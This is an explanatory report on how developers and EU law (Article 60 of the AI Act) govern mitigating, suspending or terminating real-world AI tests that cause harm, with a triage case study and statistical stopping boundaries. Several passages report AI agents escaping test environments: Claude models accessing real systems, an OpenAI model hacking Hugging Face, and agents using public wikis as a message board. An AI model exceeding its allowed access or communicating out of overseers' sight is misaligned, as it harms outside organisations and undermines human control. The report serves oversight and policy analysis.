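# Escalation rules for halting real-world tests of AI systems that cause harm

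## Real-world tests and the rule to mitigate, suspend or terminate

A real-world test of an AI system is a time-limited trial outside the laboratory, where the system's behaviour can affect people, property or other organisations. Developers run these tests because laboratory data leave out much of what happens in use, such as staff ignoring the system's advice or trusting it too much, inputs nobody thought to collect, and people behaving differently when a machine is judging them. A trial on real people reveals some of these problems before a full launch, but it also exposes those people to them.

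When a test harms someone, the developer can change something to make the harm less likely or less severe and continue (mitigation), pause the test (suspension), or end it permanently (termination) and take the system back from everyone who has it (recall). An escalation rule, written before the test begins, specifies the response to each level of harm. The clearest written version is in Article 60 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Clinical trials have similar, older rules, under which a sponsor must act on urgent safety problems and a regulator can put a trial on hold or end it. Road testing of self-driving cars also has such rules, and an authority such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke a company's permit.

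The developer is the organisation that builds the system and runs the test. The AI Act uses the term "provider", or "prospective provider" before the system reaches the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. A test subject is a person who takes part in the test or on whom someone uses the system. A bystander, such as a pedestrian who steps in front of a test car, can be hurt without having had a chance to consent or withdraw.

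### Three kinds of test

A company that has built software to rank job applicants might want to know whether the rankings hold up outside its own data. It could persuade an employer to try the software on live vacancies for three months while recruiters keep reading the applications themselves. The AI Act classes employment as a high-risk use. Annex III of the Act also lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, essential services, policing, migration control and the courts, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The EU funds some of the facilities where developers can run such trials. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026) describes four, including one for healthcare, that help companies test AI and robots in real conditions before sale.

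Testing a self-driving car on public roads is a harder case. The car can cause instant physical harm, and most of the people at risk never agreed to take part. The developer cannot limit the test to a few volunteers, because much of what it needs to learn is about other road users.

A newer problem is that tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can harm outsiders. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators give it a target network to attack, and that network is sometimes connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluation environment was misconfigured. In a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, the model Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet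 access and took a series of unauthorised actions there. Nobody enrols as a subject in such tests, and the organisations harmed did not know that one was under way.

### Where a test shades into a launch

To an employer, a three-month trial of software that ranks job applicants looks much the same as the first three months after buying it. Article 3(57) of the AI Act, as amended in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a real-world test as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as putting the system on the market or into service. But this exemption applies only if the developer meets every condition in Article 60, or in Article 57, which covers tests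 inside "regulatory sandboxes" that an authority supervises. If the developer skips a condition, such as getting applicants' consent, the trial starts to look like an ordinary launch.

Price does not determine whether a deployment is a test or a launch. A system can be on the market even if the developer gives it away, so a free pilot may be a launch, and Article 60 does not prohibit charging during a test.

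There is more dispute over how the Act applies to AI agents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not real-world testing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an EU investigation of both companies, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases at all. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with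 Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, possibly not before January, though its spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, Article 60 is a poor fit for these incidents. It covers high-risk systems, and under the definition of a test, the developer is trying the system for its intended purpose. A general-purpose model that evaluators run without its cyber safeguards, to see how well it attacks computers, hardly matches either description. So the best-known harmful tests of 2026 probably fell outside the one article that sets out when a developer must mitigate, suspend or terminate a test. Punto Informatico notes that both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them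 to reduce risks, report safety incidents and take corrective measures.

### What Article 60 asks of a developer

Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to high-risk systems in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Those products' own testing rules still apply, as does any ethics review that EU or national law requires.

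The developer first writes a testing plan, which sets out the test's aims, methods, population, area, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that approves and supervises real-world tests, in the country where the test will run. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval, in which case the developer needs explicit authorisation. If the regulator is overloaded, a test can therefore begin without anyone there having read the plan or checked whether it contains an escalation rule.

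The test may last only as long as its aims require, up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six months without new approval, but must notify the authority beforehand and explain why. The developer must also register the test in an EU database (tests for policing and migration control go into a non-public part), have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, and protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. If a deployer takes part, the two sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. This matters when something goes wrong, because the employer's recruiters may well notice the problem before the software company does.

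Subjects must consent beforehand. The developer has to tell them the aims and length of the test, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or ignored. They can also ask the developer to delete their personal data immediately. If asking for consent would make a law enforcement test impossible, the police can go ahead without it, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and that their data is deleted afterwards.

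Both the developer and the deployer must oversee the test through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. A recruiter who can see that a ranking is wrong but cannot overrule it would lack the necessary authority.

The last condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This limits the possible harm in advance by excluding tests whose mistakes nobody can undo. How far the condition reaches is less clear, because many outputs are reversible only until somebody acts on them. A recruiter can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but not after the job has gone to someone else.

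### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Cars, aircraft and trains fall under Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in this section because they have their own sectoral laws. The Omnibus moved machinery, including factory robots, into this section too. The new Article 60a lets Member States allow real-world tests of all these products. A state that chooses to do so must adopt a testing framework, alone or jointly with others, and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. The original 2025 proposal, as published on the Council of the EU's website, presented wider real-world testing as a benefit to the car industry.

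A framework must provide for a testing plan agreed by the developer and the national authority, which seems to rule out approval by silence. It must also carry over most of Article 60, including consent, oversight, the six-month limit and all of paragraph 7. Six months, or a year with the extension, is short for self-driving cars, which companies tend to test on public roads for years. It is hard to tell from the text whether national permit schemes for road tests can continue alongside Article 60a without that limit.

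A framework need not require that outputs be reversible, because it must carry over only points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4), and reversibility is point (k). Recital 27 of the European Union's amending regulation, which explains the new article, gives no reason for the omission. The most likely reason is that some outputs, such as a braking decision that leads to a collision, cannot be reversed. But the omission removes the condition that limits damage in advance for the products most able to kill a bystander, so more depends on paragraph 7, which deals with harm after it occurs.

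### Reading Article 60(7)

The developer must report any serious incident found during the test to the market surveillance authority. A serious incident is, roughly, a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The developer must then mitigate the problem immediately or, failing that, either suspend the test until it has done so or terminate it. It must also establish a procedure for promptly recalling the system when the test is terminated.

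Suppose the company discovers that its ranking software marked down every applicant over fifty, in breach of EU equality law. What must it do immediately?

The company has to mitigate at once, but the wording leaves room for argument over whether the test may continue while engineers prepare a fix. On the strict reading, "immediate" describes the protection and not the decision to provide it. This fits the rest of the sentence better, because a suspension runs until mitigation "takes place", and a correction that is only scheduled has not taken place. The company may then continue the test only if some measure already protects applicants, even a crude one such as hiding all scores from the recruiters, and it can make the proper repair later. The lenient reading relies on the verb "adopt". A company adopts a measure when it decides on it, so it could schedule a corrected model for next week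 and keep ranking people in the meantime.

"Failing that" is harder to interpret. It could mean that no mitigation exists, that the company tried one and it did not work, or that the company has not put one in place. Under the second reading, the company would learn that its fix had failed only from a second incident. The grammar favours the broadest meaning, because "that" refers to adopting immediate measures, so a company that has not adopted them, for whatever reason, must suspend the test.

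The rule for sandboxes is clearer. Article 57(11), in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires "adequate mitigation" of significant risks and lets the authority suspend testing "if no effective mitigation is possible". Article 60(7) uses neither "adequate" nor "effective", so a company could argue that any mitigation measure is enough outside a sandbox. A regulator would have good reason to reject that reading because it would make the duty nearly empty, but the text does not rule it out.

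Article 60 gives even less guidance on termination. The phrase "or otherwise terminate it" could make termination a last resort, for harm that nobody can mitigate, or an option open to the company from the first day. The article has no criterion for when a suspended test must end, and no rule on whether the six-month limit keeps running during a suspension. The sentence on recall is also ambiguous, because "upon such termination" could fix either when the company recalls the system or when it writes the procedure. A company that starts drafting a recall procedure after ending the test is unlikely to recall the system promptly, so it is sensible to have one ready before the test starts.

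The rule also does not grade serious incidents by severity. The same wording covers a death and a serious loss of property, and in both cases the first option is to mitigate and continue. Read literally, the rule could allow a developer whose system killed someone to resume testing the next day if it had a credible patch.

Article 60(7) applies only to serious incidents. If the software scrambles one ranking in ten and a recruiter catches the errors in time, the company has no duty under it to report, mitigate or pause. The same is true of small harms that add up over weeks. In a sandbox, a significant risk is enough to require mitigation before anybody gets hurt. Outside a sandbox, subjects can withdraw and the authority can inspect, but the developer has to write its own rule for lesser harm.

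The duty also depends on somebody noticing an incident. The earliest of the three incidents at Anthropic dates from April 2026, but the company began reviewing its test transcripts only on 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and, on that suspicion, stopped all its cyber evaluations. This was a wider stop than Article 60(7) would have required.

### What is in force

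Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the core of the high-risk regime does not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, and the requirements that follow from it, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

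Developers can already ask to test a system against requirements that do not yet bind anyone. But the AI Act does not stop the company with the ranking software from launching now without a test. If it launches before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to the product unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For the next year, then, the rule in Article 60(7) will in practice bind mostly developers who volunteer for it.

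Article 60 also requires the Commission to set out the detailed elements of the testing plan in an implementing act, a binding set of technical rules. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, though it has drafted one on the running of sandboxes under Article 58. The gap matters because the Act's own definition of the plan covers monitoring but not when to stop. A developer can win approval, or let the 30 days pass, with a plan that contains no stopping threshold, meaning no number, rate or kind of harmful event at which it must do more than continue the test.

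## Detecting harm and setting stopping thresholds

A stopping threshold works only if someone notices and counts harmful events. Suppose a hospital's emergency department tests an AI triage tool for six months. The tool reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and recommends how urgently a doctor should see them, and a nurse makes the final decision. The department uses it on about 50 patients a day, or roughly 9,000 in total. Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses, so a developer running this test in the EU would have to follow Article 60.

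The tool's most dangerous mistake is to rate a patient as less urgent than they are. The mistake has no visible effect at first because the patient is sitting in the waiting room, and any harm comes hours later, perhaps on another ward.

### How harmful events come to light

The quickest source is the system's own records. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, a summary of guidance from Spain's AI regulator, describes monitoring software that captures and logs indicators, raises alerts when they change and displays them to the people in charge of surveillance. The guidance is for systems already on the market, but it suits a test just as well. In the triage trial, useful indicators would include low-rated patients who went to intensive care within a day, low-rated patients who came back within three days, and how often nurses overrode the tool. Overrides are hard to interpret,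 because a rise may mean that the tool has got worse and a fall may mean that the nurses have stopped checking it.

Indicators detect only the problems someone thought to measure, so the trial also needs reports from people. Patients can complain, but someone who waited four hours cannot know that software put them at the back of the queue. The hospital should therefore pass on every complaint about waiting, even if it does not mention the tool.

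The developer depends heavily on the hospital to learn about harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act as giving a deployer, such as the hospital, 24 hours to tell the developer about a serious incident. But Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, points out that this duty covers only serious incidents and applies to Annex III systems only from December 2027. Until then, the developer's best protection is the agreement with the hospital that Article 60 already requires. The developer can write the 24-hour deadline into that agreement and extend the duty to lesser harm.

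Outsiders can also start the process. Under Article 76, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Supervision of testing in real world conditions*, a market surveillance authority may step in after the developer or "any third party" informs it of a serious incident. The third party could be a patient's family or a nurse who has given up on the official channel. Sometimes the press reports an incident first. In September 2026, as Hennis recounts, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the story, and according to Reuters, company officials had known for weeks.

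### What counts as a serious incident

The exact definition is in Article 3(49) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. A malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
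- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Whether an error counts as a serious incident depends on its outcome. If the triage tool gives a patient with a stroke the lowest rating and the nurse corrects it in time, no serious incident has occurred. The OECD calls such events "AI hazards". The AI Act does not require them to be reported, but developers should log them anyway, because near misses are far more common than deaths and often have the same causes.

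The definition does not specify what counts as "serious". The Commission was supposed to explain this in guidance due by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Technical standards do not clarify the term either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

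Although it contains placeholders, the draft is still the best evidence of the Commission's view. It covers systems on the market and does not mention real-world tests, but Article 60(7) uses the same defined term, and a regulator would probably give it the same meaning.

The draft sets a low threshold for serious harm to health, which includes hospitalisation, a longer hospital stay, temporary impairment of a body function, and extra unplanned treatment to prevent such impairment or a threat to life. In the triage trial, a delay in care caused by the tool could be a serious incident if the patient needs an additional procedure because of it, even if they recover fully.

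The bar is much higher for breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's text does not require a rights breach to be serious, but the Commission would count only breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes this to exclude one-off violations. That works badly for tests, which are deliberately small, though it may be sensible for a product with a million users, where it spares regulators many minor reports. If the triage tool consistently gave lower ratings to patients with foreign names, a few dozen people might suffer before anyone noticed, and the developer could argue that this was not a large scale. The Commission's own examples, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity, weaken that argument, since none of them has a minimum number of victims.

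For infrastructure, the word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. A crash that takes a hospital's systems down for a day would not qualify, but the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct would. The Commission considers property damage serious if it leaves the property unusable for its purpose, and the cost should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

Hennis compares the wiki episode with the four outcomes and finds that it fits none of them. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and some posts on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. Yet OpenAI said afterwards that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer that bases its stopping thresholds on the legal definition alone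 would therefore continue testing after events that most people would want it to investigate.

If the triage tool counts as a medical device, Article 73(10) limits notifications under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, and medical-device law governs reports of deaths and injuries. This limit covers only notification, and its wording does not excuse the developer from mitigating the problem or suspending the test after a death.

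### Deciding whether the system caused the harm

Patients in emergency departments get worse with or without software, so someone has to decide which harms the tool contributed to. The Commission's draft proposes a "but for" test, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the form it did without the incident. The cause can be indirect, so an incident can still count when a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. One of the draft's examples closely resembles the triage trial: a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan.

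Suppose a man arrives with chest pain, the tool rates his case as low urgency, the nurse agrees, and after three hours in the waiting room he has a heart attack that leaves permanent damage. A reviewer has to ask what would have happened without the low rating. If the nurse would have sent him straight to a doctor, the tool contributed to the harm. If the department was so crowded that urgent patients were also waiting three hours, it probably did not. Nobody can answer this reliably from memory a week later, so the trial can have nurses record their own rating before they see the tool's, which takes a few seconds per patient.

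The draft also says that causation should not extend to harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A developer might use this exception to argue that the nurse should have overruled the tool. That argument is weak where the error is predictable. Busy people tend to go along with a machine's advice, and Article 14 of the Act requires that human overseers be able to guard against this tendency, which it calls automation bias. The developer should therefore have expected that a nurse might accept a bad recommendation at four in the morning.

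Article 73 requires a report when a causal link is reasonably likely or, for a death, merely suspected. An escalation rule can use both standards. It would treat an unexplained death as linked to the tool until a review rules the link out, which is safer because the tool would otherwise keep rating patients during the review. Some halts will prove unnecessary. Clinical trials limit unnecessary halts by sorting events according to how serious they are, whether the treatment could plausibly have caused them, and whether they were already known risks. The triage trial could likewise halt only for unexpected deaths among patients with a low rating, which would exclude a terminally ill patient whose death the doctors had foreseen.

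The review also needs preserved evidence. Under Article 73(6), a developer must tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's examples of such changes include updating software, overwriting data and modifying log files. The developer should therefore save the model version, inputs and logs before it changes anything.

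Some harms have no single cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming one system and one event. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Similarly, a hospital's triage tool and its separate bed-allocation software could each delay the same patients by an hour. Under the "but for" test, both or neither might count as causes, depending on whether one hour's delay was enough to cause the harm. The reviewer should at least know which other automated systems handled the patient.

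### When one event is enough and when to count

A single death or grave injury is enough to halt a test. The plan for the triage trial can require the test to stop for an investigation after one unexpected death or lasting injury in a low-rated patient. Some events should also halt a test even if nobody gets hurt, such as staff using the tool on children in a trial for adults, or an AI agent getting out of its test environment. Anthropic applied something like this rule in July, when it stopped all its cyber evaluations on suspicion alone.

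A threshold of one case is too low for lesser harm, because such harm also happens in ordinary care. Suppose the triage trial counts every patient who gets a low rating and then waits in severe pain past the hospital's time limit, but needs no extra treatment. Suppose also that, according to hospital records, this happens to about 1 patient in 1,000 when nurses work without the tool. One such case in the trial is not enough to show that the tool is making care worse, so the threshold should depend on whether the rate is too high.

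Counting every case, regardless of who was to blame, also means that nobody has to judge causation patient by patient, which removes one opportunity to explain bad results away. If the tool makes no difference, the rate should stay near 1 in 1,000, so a clear rise above that is evidence that the tool is causing harm. However, the comparison depends on consistent record-keeping. If nurses note pain more carefully during the trial than they did before it, the rate will rise even if the tool is harmless. Comparing shifts with and without the tool, in random order, would avoid that problem.

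### A stopping boundary for the triage trial

Abraham Wald, a statistician, devised a method in the United States during the Second World War for judging a rate while the results are still coming in. It is called the sequential probability ratio test, and it needs these quantities:

- p₀, the tolerable harm rate: 1 in 1,000 uses, or 0.001
- p₁, the intolerable harm rate: 4 in 1,000 uses, or 0.004
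- α, the probability of a false alarm, which means stopping a system whose true rate is p₀: 5%
- β, the probability of a miss, which means accepting a system whose true rate is p₁: 20%
- n, the number of uses so far, and d, the number of harms so far

After every use, the developer divides the probability of the results so far at the intolerable rate, p₁, by their probability at the tolerable rate, p₀. The ratio starts at 1. Each harm multiplies it by p₁/p₀ = 4, and each use without harm multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 0.996/0.999, or about 0.997. The developer stops the test when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16 and accepts the tolerable rate when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

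The test should have an 80% chance of stopping if the true rate is intolerable, and the developer was prepared to accept a 5% chance of stopping if the rate is tolerable. The limit of 16 is the ratio of the two. Each sequence of results that ends in a stop is at least 16 times less probable at the tolerable rate than at the intolerable one, so the total chance of stopping at the tolerable rate is at most 80%/16, or 5%.

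Adding is easier than multiplying, so it is usual to take natural logarithms (ln) and keep a running score S:

S = d × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − d) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = 1.3863d − 0.0030075(n − d)

The upper limit becomes ln 16 = 2.7726 and the lower limit ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.5581. The test stops when S is at least 2.7726. Solving that for d gives the stopping boundary:

d ≥ (2.7726 + 0.0030075n)/1.3893 = 1.996 + 0.002165n

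Harms come in whole numbers, so the developer rounds up. The last column of the table swaps the two error probabilities.

| Uses (n) | 1.996 + 0.002165n | Harms that stop the test | Harm rate at that point | Harms that stop the test if α = 20% and β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.43 | 3 | 15 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 500 | 3.08 | 4 | 8 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.16 | 5 | 5 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 6.33 | 7 | 3.5 in 1,000 | 6 |

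With no harms, S falls by 0.0030075 per use and reaches the lower limit after 1.5581/0.0030075 = 518.1 uses. So the developer can accept the tolerable rate after the 519th use, which in this hospital is on the eleventh day. One harm postpones that to the 981st use, and each further harm adds about 462 uses.

At 200 uses, it takes three harms to stop the test, which is 15 times the tolerable rate. The threshold is this high early on because a couple of unlucky patients can make a decent system look terrible. The method still reaches a decision after about 900 uses on average, whichever of the two rates is true, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error limits would need about 1,700 and give no answer before the end. The true chance of a false alarm is also nearer 3% than 5%, because each harm raises the score by a large jump, so the one that crosses the limit usually carries the score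 well past it.

The 20% chance of a miss is harder to defend. Researchers commonly accept it when they test whether a treatment works, where a miss means overlooking a useful treatment. In the triage trial, a miss means the hospital keeps using a tool that leaves patients in severe pain four times as often as it should. If the two error rates are swapped, the trial stops one harm sooner at every point in the table, and the developer needs 922 uses without harm instead of 519 before it can accept the tolerable rate. A developer that keeps the conventional figures ought to explain why it is more concerned about a false alarm than a miss.

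The gap between the two rates matters even more. If the hospital considered a rate of 2 in 1,000 intolerable, instead of 4 in 1,000, the developer would need 1,556 uses without harm before accepting the tool. Even if the tool was fine, the test would take over 4,000 uses on average, nearly half the trial. No formula lets a small test distinguish slightly harmful systems from safe ones.

Wald's test also ends once the score reaches either limit, but the tool keeps running after the developer has accepted it. If the developer let the score go on falling, 3,000 harmless uses would take it to about −9, and a faulty software update would then have to hurt nine people before the alarm went off. The developer can avoid this by resetting the score to zero after each acceptance, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Over 9,000 uses, a tool that causes harm at exactly the tolerable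 rate has roughly a one in four chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Running an ordinary significance test every evening would be simpler, but it would make false alarms more likely. Such a test signals excess harm when a count this high would have less than a 5% chance of arising at the tolerable rate. The 5% applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to end the trial because a stop is final.

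In the triage trial, an ordinary test would count one harm in the first 51 uses, or two in the first 355, as significant. If the developer ran the test after every patient, a tool that caused harm at exactly the tolerable rate would have about a 14% chance of setting off a false alarm within 2,000 uses, nearly three times the nominal 5%. That chance grows as the trial goes on, and a false alarm becomes certain if testing continues indefinitely. After a few false alarms, staff are likely to start ignoring the alarms.

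Clinical trials limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with five equally spaced looks stops for benefit at the first look only if the treatment beats the comparison by 4.56 standard errors, a measure of how much results vary by chance. By the last look, the threshold falls to 2.04, close to the usual 1.96 for a single test. This keeps the risk of a false alarm over all five looks at 5%.

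The boundary for harm is usually looser than the one for benefit, so weaker evidence is enough to cross it. Some protocols require three standard errors to stop for benefit but only about two to stop for harm. A trial that stops early for benefit has to convince doctors to change what they do, and it gives up the chance to learn about long-term side effects. A trial that stops for harm only has to justify not exposing more people, and continuing until the proof of injury was overwhelming would be indefensible. However, a looser boundary can end the trial of a good treatment that looks harmful for a while by chance. This is one reason trials leave the decision to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that treats the boundary as strong advice. The reasoning for a looser harm boundary also supports the swapped errors in the triage trial.

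### Where thresholds fail

Counting harms does not work when they are both rare and severe. If the triage tool causes a death once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 9,000 uses has about a 41% chance of recording no such deaths. A trial without deaths is therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe, and using it on a million patients would cause about a hundred deaths on average. Near misses, such as cases where a nurse catches a dangerously low urgency rating in time, may reveal the problem before anyone dies.

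Under-reporting can lead a developer to accept a harmful tool. If the true rate is the intolerable 4 in 1,000 but busy staff record only half the cases, the developer sees 2 in 1,000. In nearly three out of four such trials, the score falls to the lower limit and the developer accepts the tool. Adjusting the boundary can't correct for this unless someone knows what share of cases is missing. The hospital can estimate that share by checking the full records of a random sample of low-rated patients, including those about whom nobody complained.

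Some harms also take time to appear. If a patient's complaint typically arrives a week after the visit, the count always includes about 350 recent uses recorded as harmless before anyone knows whether they were. These lower the score by about 1.05, two-thirds of the way from zero to acceptance. The developer should add a harm to the score as soon as it hears of one, but count a use as harmless only after the week has passed. This delays acceptance by a week and errs on the side of stopping.

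An average can hide harm that falls on one group. Suppose one patient in ten does not speak the local language, and the tool, which relies partly on what patients say, leaves 10 in 1,000 of them in severe pain and none of the others. The overall rate is the tolerable 1 in 1,000, so the score would most likely end in acceptance. A separate score for that group would usually catch the problem, but only after about 300 of those patients, or two months of the trial. Separate scores also raise the chance of a false alarm, which could reach about 23% with five groups at 5% each. The developer can instead give each group a 1% false-alarm limit, which raises the stopping point at 200 uses from three harms to four. The developer also has to name the groups before the trial, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

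The calculation also assumes that every use carries the same independent risk. A software fault could break that assumption by harming four patients within a few hours of one night shift. The boundary would probably stop the trial, and rightly, but a reviewer should check whether the harms share a cause before using them to estimate the tool's usual rate of harm.

The last weakness is that the developer can reinterpret the results or change the threshold once harms occur. When the fifth harm arrives at 1,000 uses, the developer has money, reputation and months of work at stake, and it can usually find a reason not to count one of the five. If it reclassifies one patient's pain as moderate, the trial is back below the boundary. It can also change the harm rates used to set the boundary. If it decides at that point that 2 in 1,000 was tolerable all along, the stopping point at 1,000 uses rises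 from five harms to seven.

The developer may be right that the hospital's old records understated the normal rate, and a rule that nobody could ever correct would stop some good tests unnecessarily. But the developer should make that case while the test is halted, to someone who gains nothing from restarting it. A sensible plan lets the developer tighten a threshold at any time but requires outside agreement to loosen one. It also has people who do not know the current count decide which cases qualify as harm.

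## Reducing harm while the test continues

Many problems show up before the count of harms reaches a stopping boundary. A nurse may notice that the triage tool gives low ratings to patients who speak through an interpreter, or a weekly check may show that ratings got worse after a software update. The developer can often respond without halting the trial. The options range from changing one patient's rating to replacing the model. Broader changes protect more people but disrupt more of the trial.

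### Measures short of a halt

The narrowest response is to correct decisions one at a time. If a senior nurse rechecks every low rating, she can move a wrongly rated patient up the queue within minutes. She needs a log that ties each rating to a patient, and an override that changes the hospital's queue as well as the tool's screen. If 30 of the day's 50 patients get a low rating and each recheck takes ten minutes, she also needs five hours a day. The tool keeps making the same mistake, so any error she misses still affects a patient.

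If the errors come from one kind of input, such as notes that have passed through translation software, the developer can have the tool return no rating for those notes. This takes minutes if the engineers built in a switch for it and days if they have to release new software. Withholding the rating is safer than blanking the input, because a model trained on complete records may behave unpredictably when a field is empty. Patients remain at risk if the filter fails to recognise their notes as translated.

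Excluding a group of patients reduces harm even when nobody knows the cause. If all the harm falls on the one patient in ten who does not speak the local language, nurses can rate those patients without the tool, starting with the next shift. The hospital needs a reliable way to identify the group before the tool runs, perhaps a box for the receptionist to tick. Patients who speak a little of the language stay exposed if nobody ticks the box for them. The trial also stops producing evidence about the excluded group, so its results cannot support using the tool on them later.

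A developer can also limit where or when the system runs. After several harms in one night shift, it could restrict the triage tool to daytime, when a senior doctor is in the department. For a self-driving car, it could restrict the roads on which the software will drive. Either limit needs only a schedule or boundary that the software enforces, and takes effect within hours. But the time or place of the harms may not explain them. If the cause was an update that engineers installed that evening, the faulty version will still be running in the morning.

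The hospital tool has little autonomy to lower because it only makes recommendations, but the developer could reduce its influence by letting it raise a nurse's rating and never lower it. Then no patient would wait longer because the tool underrated them. This takes a small software change and a staff briefing. The remaining harm falls on other patients. If the tool wrongly raises one patient in ten, five people a day go ahead of others who need a doctor more. With an AI agent, the developer can withdraw internet access or require a person to approve each action. These limits work at once if the surrounding software enforces them, though someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will soon approve them without reading them.

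The hospital can also put the nurses fully back in charge while the tool keeps running with its ratings hidden, which for patients is nearly the same as a suspension. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, took a similar step when it returned to human drivers on freeways. The switch takes minutes if people who can do the job are still there, as the nurses are, but it might take months for an employer that had dismissed its recruiters. Ordinary human error remains, which in the triage example means severe pain for about 1 patient in 1,000. The trial can still compare the hidden ratings with what happened to patients, but it no longer shows how nurses react to the ratings.

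Finally, the developer can return to an earlier version. This requires a saved copy of the old model and its settings, and the old version must still work with the hospital's current data. Reinstalling it in one hospital might take an hour. Going back helps only if the problem began with an update, not if the tool has underrated the same patients since the first day. It also brings back any faults the update fixed.

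All of these measures are available only if engineers have built the controls for them in advance. A developer that lists them in the testing plan can use them later without departing from what the authority approved. The authority can also impose such changes itself, because Article 76 of the AI Act, which Springlex reproduces, lets it require the developer and the hospital to modify any aspect of the test.

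### A graded list for frontier models

An early version of such a list for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They were concerned with catastrophic misuse of models already on sale, such as somebody using one to design a pathogen, but most of their measures would work in a test too. They sort them into five categories:

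- restrictions on users, such as blocking an account or keeping access only for an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or stopping the model from setting its own sub-goals
- restrictions on uses, such as barring high-stakes applications or web browsing
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to destroying it

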